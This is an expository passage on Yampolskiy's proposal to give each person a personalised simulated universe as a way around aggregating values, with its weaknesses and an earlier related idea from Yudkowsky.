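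### A world for each person

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, proposes giving each person a separate simulated universe that adapts to their values, so that different people's values don't have to be combined. He assumes that an AI has already learned what each person wants. A person could have adventures, or be king over subjects who seem real but have no experiences of their own. Nobody would have to compromise even on small details, and people could undo things they regret.

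If each person had their own simulated universe, as Yampolskiy proposes, each would need a recording, and nobody would have to stand for anybody else. This works well for wishes about one's own life, such as where to live or what music to hear. But people also care about what happens to others. A father wants his actual daughter to be happy, and a copy of her in his universe wouldn't help her. Yampolskiy suggests that people should probably forget they are in a simulation, which would hide the difference from the father without giving him what he wanted. He would also let people share a universe if they accept a common set of values, and split up through a "divorce". They would have to compromise again, though in small groups.

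Yampolskiy acknowledges several weaknesses in his proposal. People with extreme preferences might want to stop others from living as they choose, and might attack other universes or the computers that run them. A superintelligent system would have to run the physical world and divide resources among the universes. He also mentions that copies of a person from different points in their life could each have their own universe. Everyone would still have to decide together whether ten copies of one person should get ten shares of the computing power, since this can't be settled within a private universe.

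His proposal also needs a shared rule about cruelty. He would let people be cruel in their own universes, which is harmless only if the characters they mistreat feel nothing. If a very detailed character can suffer, somebody has to decide whether to protect it from the universe's owner.

Fifteen years earlier, Yudkowsky had considered giving everyone their own wish. He thought it could make sense as a final arrangement but not as a starting point. Humanity as a whole could choose separate worlds later, but people who began in separate worlds would have no way to revise the rules that separated them. So the programmers would have to get those rules right the first time, including the rule about who counts as an individual. A six-month-old baby may have no wish to grow up, so an AI that followed only the baby's wishes might never let it become an adult.
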